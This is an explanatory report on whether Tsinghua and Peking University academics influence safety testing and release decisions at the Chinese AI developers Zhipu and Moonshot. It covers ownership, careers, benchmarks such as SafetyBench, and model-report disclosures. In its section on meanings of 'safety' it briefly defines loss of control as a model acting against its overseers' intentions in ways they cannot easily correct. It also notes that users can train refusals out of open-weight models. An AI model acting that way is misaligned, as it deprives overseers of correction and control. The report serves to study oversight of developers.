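# Do Chinese university researchers shape safety practice at Zhipu, Moonshot and other AI developers?

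## The firms, the universities and the question of influence

Zhipu and Moonshot AI are Beijing companies that build large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Both are frontier developers, meaning their models are at or near the best capability available at the time. People from a Tsinghua University laboratory founded Zhipu, and Tsinghua graduates founded Moonshot. Researchers at Peking University, the city's other leading university, work on making AI models safer, including Chinese models. It is an open question whether academics at the two universities affect how the companies train, test and release their models, or mostly supply papers, tests and data that the companies can use or ignore.

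### Two firms and two universities

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models and grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory that Tsinghua's computer science department set up in 1996. Tang Jie, Zhang Peng, Liu Debing and others founded the company to put the laboratory's research to use and gave it an office in Tsinghua's science park, according to 范 and 薄 (2026), in *“大模型第一股”昨天市值破万亿港元，今天股价跌超14%*. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its GLM-5.2, released that June, was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*. Its flagship since 23 November has been GLM-5.4, which runs one set of layers repeatedly so that it can reason for longer without more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Zhipu's managers expect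 to follow it in December with GLM-5.5, which would have about 3 trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the current base model, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 with three fellow Tsinghua alumni, and its models are called Kimi. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and an upgrade, K3.1 Pro, in October. The upgrade has 2.8 trillion parameters and entered the Intelligence Index of the evaluator Artificial Analysis in fourth place, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot's last reported funding round valued it at about $50 billion. It is still private but hopes to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

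Tsinghua's influence in Chinese AI extends well beyond these two firms. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns and runs the leading companies, starts from a 2025 list of fifty-two industry leaders, five of whom work at Tsinghua. Tsinghua professors sit on the government's AI advisory bodies, and the university still owns a small stake in Zhipu. Some of its academics also hold posts in business. Zhang Bo, who helped start AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. Tang Jie remains a professor of computer science, and China Daily gave only his university title when it quoted him in October on how far China still has to catch up.

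Neither firm came out of Peking University, so any influence the university has on them must come through other channels. Yang Yaodong, one of the academics on WireScreen's list, works on alignment (defined below) at the university, and his group publishes datasets and training methods that any developer can download. Huang Tiejun, a professor in the university's School of Computer Science, chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a nonprofit laboratory that was among the first organisations in China to build large language models.

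### How developers make and test a safer model

Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers and users intend and avoid harm. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two answers to the same question and mark the one they find better or safer. A collection of such marked pairs is a preference dataset. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every answer a score, $r$, in such a way that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

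$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two answers have equal scores, people would be equally likely to pick either one, and if A leads by two points, they would pick A about 88% of the time. In the last step, the developer trains the main model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, because without the penalty the model tends to produce answers that score well but help nobody. The people who mark the pairs, and those who write their instructions, therefore have some say in what the finished model will refuse to do. A firm that trains on a university's preference dataset also adopts the university's judgement about which answers are better.

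Safety testing takes two main forms. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It lets anyone compare how safely different models answer or act, but a firm can train towards a test it knows in advance. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful behaviour or dangerous capability out of a model, and change tactics when an attempt fails. This reveals more unexpected behaviour than a benchmark does, but two teams rarely produce comparable results. Developers publish some of this work in a model report, the technical paper or model card that accompanies a model.

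Zhipu and Moonshot both publish model weights, or parameters, which lets anyone download, run and modify the models. The developer cannot take a model back after release, and users can train away its refusals, so any testing the firm wants to act on has to happen before then. One response is staged release, in which the firm gives limited access first and publishes the weights only after further tests.

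Zhipu opened its GLM-5.4 model to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November. It said that the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) would follow once a safety assessment was complete, and it planned to publish the weights "in a responsible manner" (罗, 2026, *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*). The API opened nine days later. IT之家 covered the price and architecture in *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026), but did not say who had carried out the assessment or what they had found.

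### Three meanings of "safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese companies, officials and academics use it for at least three concerns. Content safety means keeping a model's output within state rules, including political ones, which is why public chatbots must go through a government filing process. Misuse means using a model to do harm, especially to carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot easily correct.

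Progress on one of these does not necessarily bring progress on the others. A model that declines every political question may still write working attack code. When Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, it removed cybersecurity data from parts of the training process, and the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a comparable version without the safeguards. This is measurable progress against misuse, but it has no bearing on whether the model would deceive its operators.

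Official language adds to the confusion. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference that "controllability", a stock term in Chinese AI policy, can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi Jinping spoke at the conference of "loss of control" (失控), his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI. Arcesati thinks he was probably referring to AI systems misbehaving, but she doubts that China's leaders yet share the international safety community's worries about alignment.

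The academics also use the words in different ways. Zhang Bo separates deliberate misuse, for which he wants legal constraints and public scrutiny, from accidents, for which he recommends rigorous evaluation and supervision from research through to use. That is close to the distinction above. Yet Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts a 2022 speech in which he also said that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably, a much more ordinary problem than a capable system working against its makers. So when a professor or a firm claims to have improved "safety", readers need to check which kind is meant.

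### Two answers

The case for influence starts with personal ties between university researchers and the firms. A researcher who finds a flaw in a model can call someone at the firm who already trusts her. Former students on the staff know how their old laboratory's tests work and which ones are good. Firms seldom let outsiders examine a model before release, and are more likely to allow it for people they know. The Wire China's 2025 profile of Moonshot names Tang Jie among Yang Zhilin's mentors, which means that a co-founder of Zhipu helped to train the head of its rival, Moonshot. Such researchers may also have room to make a difference. Logogram argues that the party-state constrains and prods Chinese companies but does not fully drive them, and that leading scientists help to shape the ideas on which both policy and technology draw.

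But a shared history in machine learning doesn't guarantee that people at firms and universities will discuss safety, since they may care more about other things. Yang's best-known academic work, XLNet, is a better way of training language models. A firm can also offer academics money, computers and unreleased models, and may shape the university's research more than the university shapes its products.

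The opposite view is that closeness between universities and firms produces publications, while competitors, investors and regulators determine what the firms do. Moonshot's move to open weights fits this view. The company kept Kimi closed until after DeepSeek, a competitor from Hangzhou, won worldwide attention with open models in early 2025. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology sectors at Princeton, told The Wire China that copying a leading company's choice is less risky than holding back. Zhipu's plans for its investors' money also fit. When it raised $5 billion in September 2026, it earmarked about 60% for next-generation models and a system by which its models help to train themselves, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing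 of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what firms may publish. If she is right, regulation could make a firm much more careful without any persuasion from professors.

Sceptics can also point to what academics do with the power they already have. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and has since urged faster work on defences against AI risks. Logogram finds no matching allocation of resources at the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs and which has not been a major producer of safety research. If a scientist's stated views do not visibly move his own laboratory, it takes some optimism to expect them to move a listed company. (The same essay does reject the idea that such statements are a show for foreigners, since most were made in Chinese to Chinese audiences.)

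Regulation complicates both answers. Tsinghua professors advise the government, so a rule that binds Zhipu may have begun as a professor's recommendation. That would be real influence, and possibly the most important kind. But the rule would apply equally to DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, so it could not show that Zhipu's closeness to Tsinghua makes any difference. In this report, a tie is a *safety channel* if, through it, a university researcher's knowledge or judgement changes what a firm does about the safety of its models. The dispute is over whether these firms' particular ties to these universities are safety channels, and how much influence they carry.

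### Four levels of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from informal contact to a cancelled launch, so the table separates four levels. Showing influence at any level requires a record that it happened and a comparison with what the firm would have done without the university.

| Level | What record would show it | What would have happened without the university |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the firm | Joint posts, shareholdings, co-written papers, former students on the staff | Would the firm have found similar people and advice elsewhere? |
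| The firm's use of university tools | A model report or published code that names the benchmark, dataset or method | Would it have used an equivalent from another laboratory, or built one? |
| A change in how a model behaves | Results for two versions of one model, with and without the university's contribution | Would other data or another method have moved the results as far? |
| A change in a decision to train, deploy or release | Minutes, dated messages or testimony that connect a researcher's finding to a changed plan | Would rivals, regulators or the firm's own testers have brought about the same decision? |

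Suppose, for example, that a university group writes a benchmark of 2,000 dangerous requests, and a firm runs its new model on it two weeks before launch. The model refuses 91% of them. The firm prints the figure in its model report, cites the group's paper, and launches on schedule without changing the model. The group can truthfully say that a frontier developer uses its benchmark, and the citation will look good in a grant application, but the group's influence has reached only the second level.

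The firm might instead study the 180 requests that the model failed to refuse, retrain it and raise the refusal rate to 97%. That would be a change in behaviour, provided that the improvement extends beyond those 2,000 questions and that the firm's own testers were not about to find the same weakness. If the firm also delayed the launch to make time for the retraining, the benchmark would have changed a decision. A delay alone is much weaker evidence. Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 in 2026, for instance, could count at the fourth level only with evidence of who or what caused it.

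The levels need not come in order. A professor who can call the founder directly might stop a release without having contributed any code, and a dataset can change a model's behaviour even if its makers have never met anyone at the firm.

Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro come close to the kind of record that the third level requires, since they cover two comparable versions, one with the safeguards and one without, and show a gap of 9.5 percentage points between them. But China Daily presents the data removal as the company's own measure and mentions no academic who proposed it, designed the test or checked the result. The figures therefore give the measure's effect quite precisely without showing whether a university had any part in it.

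### Why direct evidence is scarce

Most of the documents that would settle the question are private. Research contracts between firms and laboratories rarely become public, and neither do internal test results, except those a firm chooses to put in a model report. Release meetings have no public minutes. Moonshot did not respond to The Wire China's questions in 2025. It also declined to comment when 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) reported that it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing.

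Public statements only partly fill the gap, because firms and academics both have reason to play up a weak connection. A firm gains respectability by citing a famous university, and an academic gains standing when a famous firm uses his work. There is also pressure to stay silent. Logogram notes that prominent people in China will generally not voice beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and a researcher who had talked a firm out of a release might have good reasons not to say so.

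Stock market listings help with some of this. Zhipu's prospectus gives Tsinghua's holding to a tenth of a percentage point, and a Moonshot prospectus would disclose more about a company whose offshore parent does not file in China. But a prospectus mainly covers a company's ownership and finances. It will not normally show why a model was released when it was, or whose warnings decision-makers took seriously. Contact is therefore far easier to document than a changed decision, and one would expect a public record full of shared positions and joint papers whether or not the influence goes any further.

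## Posts, shareholdings and careers that link the universities to the firms

Tsinghua's ties to Zhipu predate either one's work on chatbots. Tang Jie completed his doctorate in the university's Knowledge Engineering Group in 2006 and stayed on to teach. That year he also launched AMiner, a search engine that analyses scientific papers and identifies their authors, co-authors and subjects. AMiner relied on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things, and so did Zhipu's early products.

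### From laboratory to listed company

Zhipu's three leaders met in the laboratory. According to Caixin Global's *This trio is charting the course for China's leading AI developer* (2026), Tang handles technology as chief scientist, Zhang Peng handles sales as chief executive, and Liu Debing handles capital as chairman. Li Juanzi and Xu Bin, who had worked with Tang and Zhang at Tsinghua, are also co-founders.

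Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that Zhipu founders Li, Tang, Xu and Zhang had taken part in a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, connects to China's Ministry of State Security. The 2.94-million-yuan project ran from 2018 to 2021 and studied how to mine social media for emerging events and links between people. EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026) reports that China's embassy in London disputed MI5's allegations and that neither Zhipu nor the founders responded to Bloomberg.

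The founders registered Zhipu on 11 June 2019 and began work on GLM, their own method of training language models, in 2020. A model with 10 billion parameters followed in 2021, one with 130 billion in 2022 and a public chatbot in 2023. TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company* (2026) put Zhipu's value at more than HK$52.8 billion when trading opened in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. By 22 June its value had reached HK$1 trillion.

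Zhipu acquired some of the research in exchange for shares. In its first funding round, a firm called Innovation Zhiyuan received about 5% of the company and paid with intellectual property valued at 20.37 million yuan. Zhiyuan is the Chinese name of the Beijing Academy of AI, where Tang was helping to lead work on large models at the time. Innovation Zhiyuan later sold most of its shares and held about 0.2% after the listing. By the end of 2025, Zhipu had registered 86 patents of its own in China.

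All this is good evidence that university research shaped what Zhipu could build. It is much weaker evidence that the research shaped Zhipu's safety practice, because the knowledge the company gained was about organising facts and training models.

### Who owns Zhipu and who controls it

A Tsinghua technology-transfer company was among Zhipu's first shareholders in 2019 and has kept a stake. Simply Wall St's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited*, a data page from June 2026, lists the stake as 15.5 million shares, or 3.48%. Longport's *UBS Rates KNOWLEDGE ATLAS* lists 3.53% and names Tsinghua's asset management company as the holder. These are almost certainly the same shares, because 15.5 million is 3.53% of the shares Zhipu planned to have at listing, and a slightly smaller percentage of the total after it sold some extra ones. In July, Zhipu arranged to sell up to 19.78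 million more shares at HK$1,588 each, according to a notice on HKEXnews, the stock exchange's publication site. If it sold them all, Tsinghua's stake fell to about 3.3%, and the September fundraising will have reduced it again.

A stake of that size carries little power. Early investors in Zhipu had special rights, including the right to receive information and nominate directors, but they lost these when Zhipu went public. Tsinghua's company now has an ordinary minority shareholder's vote, and there is no public evidence that it has used that vote to raise a question about safety.

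The founders have far more. Five of them and three partnerships that hold shares for founders and staff have agreed to vote as a bloc. The bloc held 30.22% of the shares at listing. DIGITIMES reported its stake as 36.96% in April 2025, before later investors diluted it. Liu Debing, a member of the bloc, controls the votes on about 23% of the company's shares, mostly because he runs the three partnerships. Tang held 6.10% in his own name and Li 0.76%.

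Li's own holding is about 3.4 million shares, but some data services show far more. etnet, a Hong Kong financial site, lists Li with 123 million shares and 54.80%, which would make a Tsinghua academic the majority owner of a frontier developer. The 123 million are the whole bloc's unlisted shares, which Hong Kong's disclosure rules attribute to each member, so Zhang Peng and Xu Bin are listed with the same number. The 54.80% is the bloc's percentage of the unlisted shares alone.

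The university does not control Zhipu. Its professors have real influence in the founders' bloc, but the chairman holds most of the bloc's votes.

### What Tang Jie and Li Juanzi do now

Sources disagree about whether the two academics still work at Tsinghua. labindex, an unofficial directory of AI laboratories, lists both as "formerly" of the university. In April 2025 DIGITIMES described Tang as the current director of a research centre on foundation models (large general-purpose models) at Tsinghua's AI institute, and China Daily still called him a Tsinghua professor in October 2026. The newer and better-edited source is more convincing, so Tang very probably holds both jobs. The evidence that Li still works at Tsinghua is weaker. EconoTimes found a Tsinghua profile that lists her research from 2018 to 2021, but universities are often slow to update such pages.

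Their company posts are clearer. Zhipu named its nine directors in a notice of 15 June, issued under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026). Li is a non-executive director, so she sits on the board without managing the business, a role that would fit easily around a university job. Tang is not on the board, and he was not among the directors the company named in December 2025, before its stock market listing.

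Even so, Tang is not marginal at the company. On the day of the listing he sent staff a letter confirming that GLM-5 would launch soon and announcing a new division, X-Lab, to explore new model designs and incubate projects. Someone who can tell staff what the next model is and when to expect it clearly has an opportunity to affect how the company tests it. His position also gives the public statements he made about safety in 2026 more weight than a typical professor's.

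But it is hard to call this university influence. If Tang held a model back for a month because of a worrying test result, he would be using his access and authority as chief scientist, and a chief scientist who had never taught at Tsinghua could do the same. The university would matter only if something from his academic work contributed to the decision, such as a result from his laboratory, a doctoral student's warning, or a norm that he learned from academic colleagues and would not have met in business. Tang's two jobs make this possible, but they also make it difficult for outsiders to tell which job a decision came from.

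### Students, interns and the missing safety researchers

Former students are a more ordinary link, and probably a stronger one in daily work. Zeng Aohan and Du Zhengxiao, two of the main researchers behind GLM, studied in Tang's group. Ding Ming, whose doctorate Tang supervised, led Zhipu's work on image and video generation before he joined ByteDance in 2024, so people who bring knowledge from Tsinghua to Zhipu can also take it to a competitor.

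Zhipu rewards even some interns with shares. When the company listed, 25 people had an interest in the smaller of its two staff partnerships, and 16 of them were full-time interns who worked as algorithm experts. Their main duties included writing code, research and the early training of models that handle both images and text. Young researchers who might otherwise have criticised GLM from a university therefore have a financial stake in its success.

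Zhipu's employees, and some of its advisers and consultants, accept contract clauses on confidentiality, on working for competitors and on who owns what they invent. These terms are standard in the industry, and a firm could hardly show outsiders an unreleased model without them. But a Tsinghua academic who consults for Zhipu may learn about a safety flaw that she is not free to publish, and academics who could publish it may never see it.

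Among people who move between the universities and the firms, safety researchers are much harder to find than people who train models. Of the nine people labindex names at Zhipu, four are founders or executives, five are or were researchers on GLM or the company's image and video models, and none has a safety title. A directory that short will miss many people, and an alignment researcher's job title may not mention alignment. If a doctoral student had left a university safety group to run red-teaming at Zhipu, with the power to recommend against a launch, that appointment would be better evidence of university influence on safety practice than a dozen former classmates on the pretraining team.

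The closest thing to such a move is Zhipu's purchase of Ling Xin Intelligence, which Huang Minlie of Tsinghua's computer science department founded in late 2021. Huang studies dialogue systems, and his group has also written safety tests for Chinese language models. Zhipu invested in the company in 2021 and again in 2023, and then bought all of it, according to TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI reportedly acquires AI startup Ling Xin Intelligence* (2023).

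Zhipu disclosed a price of 73 million yuan in cash for the 94.98% of the start-up that it did not already own, which values the whole company at about 77 million. An industry insider had earlier told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the deal valued it at hundreds of millions. Huang was one of the sellers. Zhipu said it made the purchase to gain a larger share of China's AI market and did not mention safety. The disclosed terms do not show whether Huang or his staff took jobs at Zhipu. The sale links Zhipu financially to a Tsinghua academic who knows a good deal about testing models, but it does not show whether he ever tested GLM for the company.

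### Moonshot's founders

Moonshot's links with Tsinghua are personal ones, through its head, Yang Zhilin, who worked with Tang Jie as an undergraduate. Yang then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, supervised by Ruslan Salakhutdinov and William Cohen, and finished it in 2019. He stayed in contact with Tang's group and, with six others, co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced GLM. He therefore helped to design the technology behind the models of Zhipu, Moonshot's rival.

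Two of Moonshot's co-founders came from computer vision, Zhou Xinyu from the Chinese company Megvii and Wu Yuxin from Facebook's AI laboratory. Like Zhipu's founders, Moonshot's trained in building capable models, and none of them became known for safety research.

Moonshot has no publicly known formal tie of the kind Zhipu has, such as a university shareholding or a serving professor in a senior post, though its engineers have written papers with Tsinghua researchers. The size of Yang's stake is not public either, because the relevant shares are in Moonshot's offshore parent. A prospectus should show how much he owns, how much control he has and whether any investor belongs to Tsinghua.

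The two companies are worth comparing because their founders learned from some of the same people, but only Zhipu has a professor as chief scientist, another academic on the board and Tsinghua among its shareholders. If formal ties to a university made a developer more careful, Zhipu's record should show more care than Moonshot's. Two companies are a very small sample, however, and Zhipu has also been on the US government's export blacklist since January 2025 and has answered to public shareholders since January 2026, either of which could affect how it releases models. The comparison is better suited to casting doubt on the effect of formal ties than to proving it. If Moonshot turned out to test its models just as thoroughly, it would be hard to argue that Tsinghua's formal ties to Zhipu make much difference.

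### Peking University and the Beijing Academy of AI

Yang Yaodong has worked close to AI developers, but not at Zhipu or Moonshot. He earned his doctorate at University College London and worked for Huawei's research arm in Britain and at King's College London before he joined Peking University. He has also led work on the safety of large models at the Beijing Academy of AI.

The academy is the most likely place for the people discussed here to have met. Huang Tiejun of Peking University chairs it, and Tang Jie was one of its vice-presidents in 2021, when it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. The academy's investment company also appears to have been among Zhipu's first outside shareholders. But the researchers' appointments did not all overlap, and sharing an employer is weak evidence that people worked together. The academy also has a thin record on safety research,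 so there is little reason to assume that it passed much safety knowledge on to Zhipu.

Yang's clearest link with a company is with PsiBot, a Beijing start-up that teaches robots to handle objects. His former student Chen Yuanpei co-founded it, and Yang himself works with it. Robots that act among people raise serious safety questions, but PsiBot does not develop GLM or Kimi, so this link gives him no influence over either.

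His group has nevertheless helped to align language models for other developers without needing a board seat at any of them. A map of posts will therefore understate Peking University's influence and may well overstate Tsinghua's.

### Companies that sell safety

University researchers can also sell their knowledge to developers. RealAI grew out of Tsinghua's AI institute in 2018. Its chief scientist is Zhang Bo, and its chief executive, Tian Tian, has a Tsinghua doctorate. One founder of Fangcun Leap, a younger safety company, is still a doctoral candidate at Tsinghua.

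There is a market for what they offer. Zhipu already pays outside companies to clean its data and evaluate its models, though it has not named them. A contract to test a model before launch could quite easily meet the definition of a safety channel, because the tester would see the model early, the developer would have asked for the findings, and there might still be time to act on them.

A weakness of commercial testing is that the developer chooses and pays the tester. A testing start-up that needs next year's contract has reason to soften bad results, and a developer that dislikes a strict tester can hire another. The developer may also decide whether anyone else reads the report. Academics who test models on public grants have more freedom to publish, but they usually have to wait until the model is on sale.

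### Access and independence

Outside scrutiny of a developer requires a researcher who can see the model, preferably before release, and who can report bad news without losing money or a job. The table shows whether the people with the best-known ties meet both conditions.

| Person | University | Company tie | Access to unreleased models at Zhipu or Moonshot | Financial interest in that firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
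| Tang Jie | Tsinghua | Chief scientist of Zhipu | Yes, as a manager | 26.8 million shares |
| Li Juanzi | Tsinghua (current post less certain) | Non-executive director of Zhipu | Can ask questions as a director | 3.4 million shares |
| Huang Minlie | Tsinghua | Sold his start-up to Zhipu | None known | Zhipu paid the sellers in cash |
| Yang Zhilin | Tsinghua graduate | Founder and head of Moonshot | Yes, as a manager | Founder's holding, size not public |
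| Yang Yaodong | Peking University | Works with PsiBot, a robotics company | None known | None known |

The more access people have to a firm's models, the less independent they are of the firm. Yang Yaodong could criticise GLM with no visible consequences for himself, but he has no known right to examine it before launch. Tang can examine it whenever he likes, but he would lose money if the launch were delayed.

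Li's board seat comes closest to combining the two. A non-executive director can ask why a test has not been run, or ask the board to discuss a launch, without having to meet the sales target the launch is meant to serve. But Li is a co-founder and votes with the founders' bloc, so she is not really an outsider. Zhipu's three independent directors, Yang Qiang, Xie Deren and Tang Ying, are better placed to object. However, boards rarely examine individual models, and outsiders will not know whether Zhipu's board has done so unless the minutes leak or a director speaks.

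An insider like Tang can order safety tests and bring his laboratory's knowledge to the company's decisions, whereas an outsider can publish a damning paper and be ignored. One can reasonably argue, then, that independence matters less than it might seem, and that Tang's job is the best thing academic safety research could hope for. But this depends on Tang wanting to use his power for safety when doing so is expensive, and neither his university chair nor his job title can show that he does.

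### What a delay would cost

In June 2026 Simply Wall St valued Tang's shares at $8.2 billion and Tsinghua's at $4.8 billion. Tsinghua's holding had been worth about $230 million at the January listing price, so its value had risen roughly twentyfold in five months. Caixin Global attributes the surge that took Zhipu to its record value in June to the launch of GLM-5.2, so the release made both Tang and the university much richer on paper.

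Zhipu's shares fell by more than 14% the day after the company's value passed HK$1 trillion. Based on the June figures, a fall of that size would take nearly $700 million off the value of Tsinghua's holding and more than $1.1 billion off Tang's. Safety test results are often ambiguous, and when they are, people who stand to lose that much may find it easier to conclude that the model is ready, even if they have no bad intentions.

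The shareholders have reasons to want caution as well as speed. A serious accident would hurt the share price, and Tsinghua's reputation is worth more to it than one investment. Chinese law also prevents everyone who held shares before the listing from selling for twelve months, so neither Tang nor the university could have rushed out a model, sold shares while investors were excited and left others with the consequences. But that restriction ends in January 2027, only weeks after Zhipu's managers hope to release GLM-5.5. Anyone who wants to sell early that year would prefer the launch to happen on time and go well.

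When Zhipu went public, it set aside about 70% of the net proceeds for research on its models and 10% each for its model-serving platform, for partnerships and investments, and for general expenses. It did not list safety separately, so investors had no safety spending figure to hold the company to, though the research budget may pay for plenty of safety work.

Tsinghua's part-ownership of Zhipu creates a conflict of interest in both its policy advice and its research. Its professors advise the government on AI and help to draft rules that Zhipu would have to follow. The same conflict arises when a Tsinghua laboratory publishes a benchmark on which Zhipu's GLM does well. Readers would want to know that the researchers' employer owns part of the company, even if the researchers hold no shares, have never spoken to anyone at Zhipu and have produced a sound result.

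## Joint papers and the safety sections of GLM and Kimi reports

Most of the Chinese groups that publish research on the safety of frontier models are at universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has surveyed these groups since 2023. Its surveys are a good guide to who has knowledge that a developer could use, but they don't show whether Zhipu or Moonshot used any of it. The best public evidence on that is in the reports the two companies publish about their own models.

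### What the surveys count

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It includes only work on large general-purpose models and on AI for scientific research, which leaves out many safety papers about smaller models. It counts a research group as a key group if at least one member was among the last two or three authors on three or more papers, since those positions usually go to the people who guided the work.

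Eleven groups qualified, most of them in universities. The companies included ByteDance and Microsoft's research arm in Asia. Output grew from about 6 papers a month in mid-2023 to nearly 15 a month over the following half-year.

One of the eleven entries combines two Tsinghua bodies, the Conversational AI group and the Foundation Model Research Center. Concordia merged them because Huang Minlie, who had sold his start-up to Zhipu, led all the relevant work at both. The Foundation Model Research Center is apparently the centre that DIGITIMES says Tang Jie directs. If so, a good part of Tsinghua's published safety research came from a centre run by Zhipu's chief scientist.

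Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the survey on 14 July 2026. The new edition includes 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), it counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had co-written roughly one in ten.

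EconoTimes gives no figure for papers with an author from an AI developer, and the number of groups is a poor substitute. Professors are usually listed last, so Concordia's method favours universities. If a Zhipu intern did most of the work on a paper supervised by a Tsinghua professor, it would count towards the professor's group. The share of joint papers could therefore be much higher than the list of groups suggests. But even an exact count would establish only the first level of influence, contact with the firm, because two people can write a paper together about a model that neither has the power to change.

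### What three model reports disclose

Model reports are closer to the product, but they seldom contain safety results. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had the result available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

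The headline figure probably makes the flagship models look worse than they are. The nine firms average about 95 releases each, out of 857 in total, and many of those must be small variants that no company would test separately. Firms may also have run tests without publishing the results. But nine published results in five years is still very few, and a result that appears after launch is weak evidence that anyone considered it beforehand.

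Three of the fuller reports can be compared directly. *ChatGLM* (Team GLM, 2024) describes the models up to GLM-4. *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025) covers the model Zhipu released in July 2025, and *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) covers the model Moonshot released the same month.

| | GLM-4 | GLM-4.5 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University authors | Yes, from Tsinghua | Yes, Tsinghua shares the byline with Zhipu | None named |
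| Space for safety tests | A short section | One paragraph and a table | A section on method and results |
| Test used | SafetyBench | SafetyBench | Automated attacks, with human review |
| Who made the test | A team led from Tsinghua | A team led from Tsinghua | Promptfoo, an American start-up |
| Reported effect on training | A red team collected harmful answers, and staff corrected them for further training | None mentioned with the results | Moonshot trained the model against generated attacks, but linked no change to the final tests |
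| Reported effect on release | None | None | None |

The GLM-4 column has the best sign that test results changed a model. Testers found bad answers, people rewrote them, and the developer trained on the corrected versions. But the report does not say whether the testers came from Zhipu or Tsinghua, and it gives no scores from before and after the corrections, so readers cannot tell how much the model improved or who deserves the credit.

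Zhipu's 2025 report is weaker on safety than Moonshot's, so Zhipu's formal ties to Tsinghua do not seem to have produced more careful testing. Moonshot used software that writes hostile prompts and disguises them in several ways, such as hiding a request in a story or approaching a forbidden subject over several turns. Such prompts are much closer than a multiple-choice exam to what a malicious user would do. Moonshot's test used only three prompts in each language for every combination of harm and disguise, so its percentages are rough. But Moonshot had no professor in a senior post and still found a reasonable tool elsewhere, which makes it hard to argue that a developer needs a university to supply one.

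The timing of reports also limits their use. Moonshot published a 47-page technical report together with the weights of Kimi K3, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so outsiders would have found any problem in the report too late to affect that release.

### GLM-4.5's score on SafetyBench

SafetyBench is a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese that Zhang, Lei, Wu and colleagues published in 2023. Its seven categories cover mental health, physical health, ethics, crime, offensiveness, bias, and threats to privacy or property. A question might describe someone who reads a colleague's private messages and ask which of several opinions about it is right. The model picks a letter, and a program marks the answer.

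Most of SafetyBench's authors worked at Tsinghua, and its last two authors are Tang Jie and Huang Minlie. *GLM-4.5* lists both men among its eight advisers, along with Li Juanzi and Xu Bin, two more of Zhipu's founders. Its contributors include a Lindong Wu, almost certainly SafetyBench's third author. So people who wrote SafetyBench also worked on a model that was tested on it.

The report credits Huang as an advisor, which shows that he had some part in GLM, as the sale of his start-up did not. However, "advisor" could mean anything from weekly meetings to one conversation about benchmarks. The report lists its contributors alphabetically, without individual affiliations or duties, so readers can't tell from the list who ran the safety test.

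GLM-4.5 scored 89.87 out of 100, compared with 90.48 for Kimi K2 and 89.71 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Zhipu described the three results as comparable, which is fair because the highest and lowest are only 0.77 points apart.

A benchmark is a sample of all the questions its authors could have asked, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

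$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8987 \times 0.1013}{11{,}435}} \approx 0.0028$$

The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so GLM-4.5's score would be 89.87 plus or minus 0.55 points. The margin for the gap between two models tested on separate sets of questions would be about 0.77 points, which is larger than Kimi K2's lead of 0.61 points.

But all the models answered the same questions, and this changes the error. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which is better. Only those on which exactly one of them is right affect the gap. If these make up a proportion $d$ of the total, the standard error of the gap is approximately

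$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

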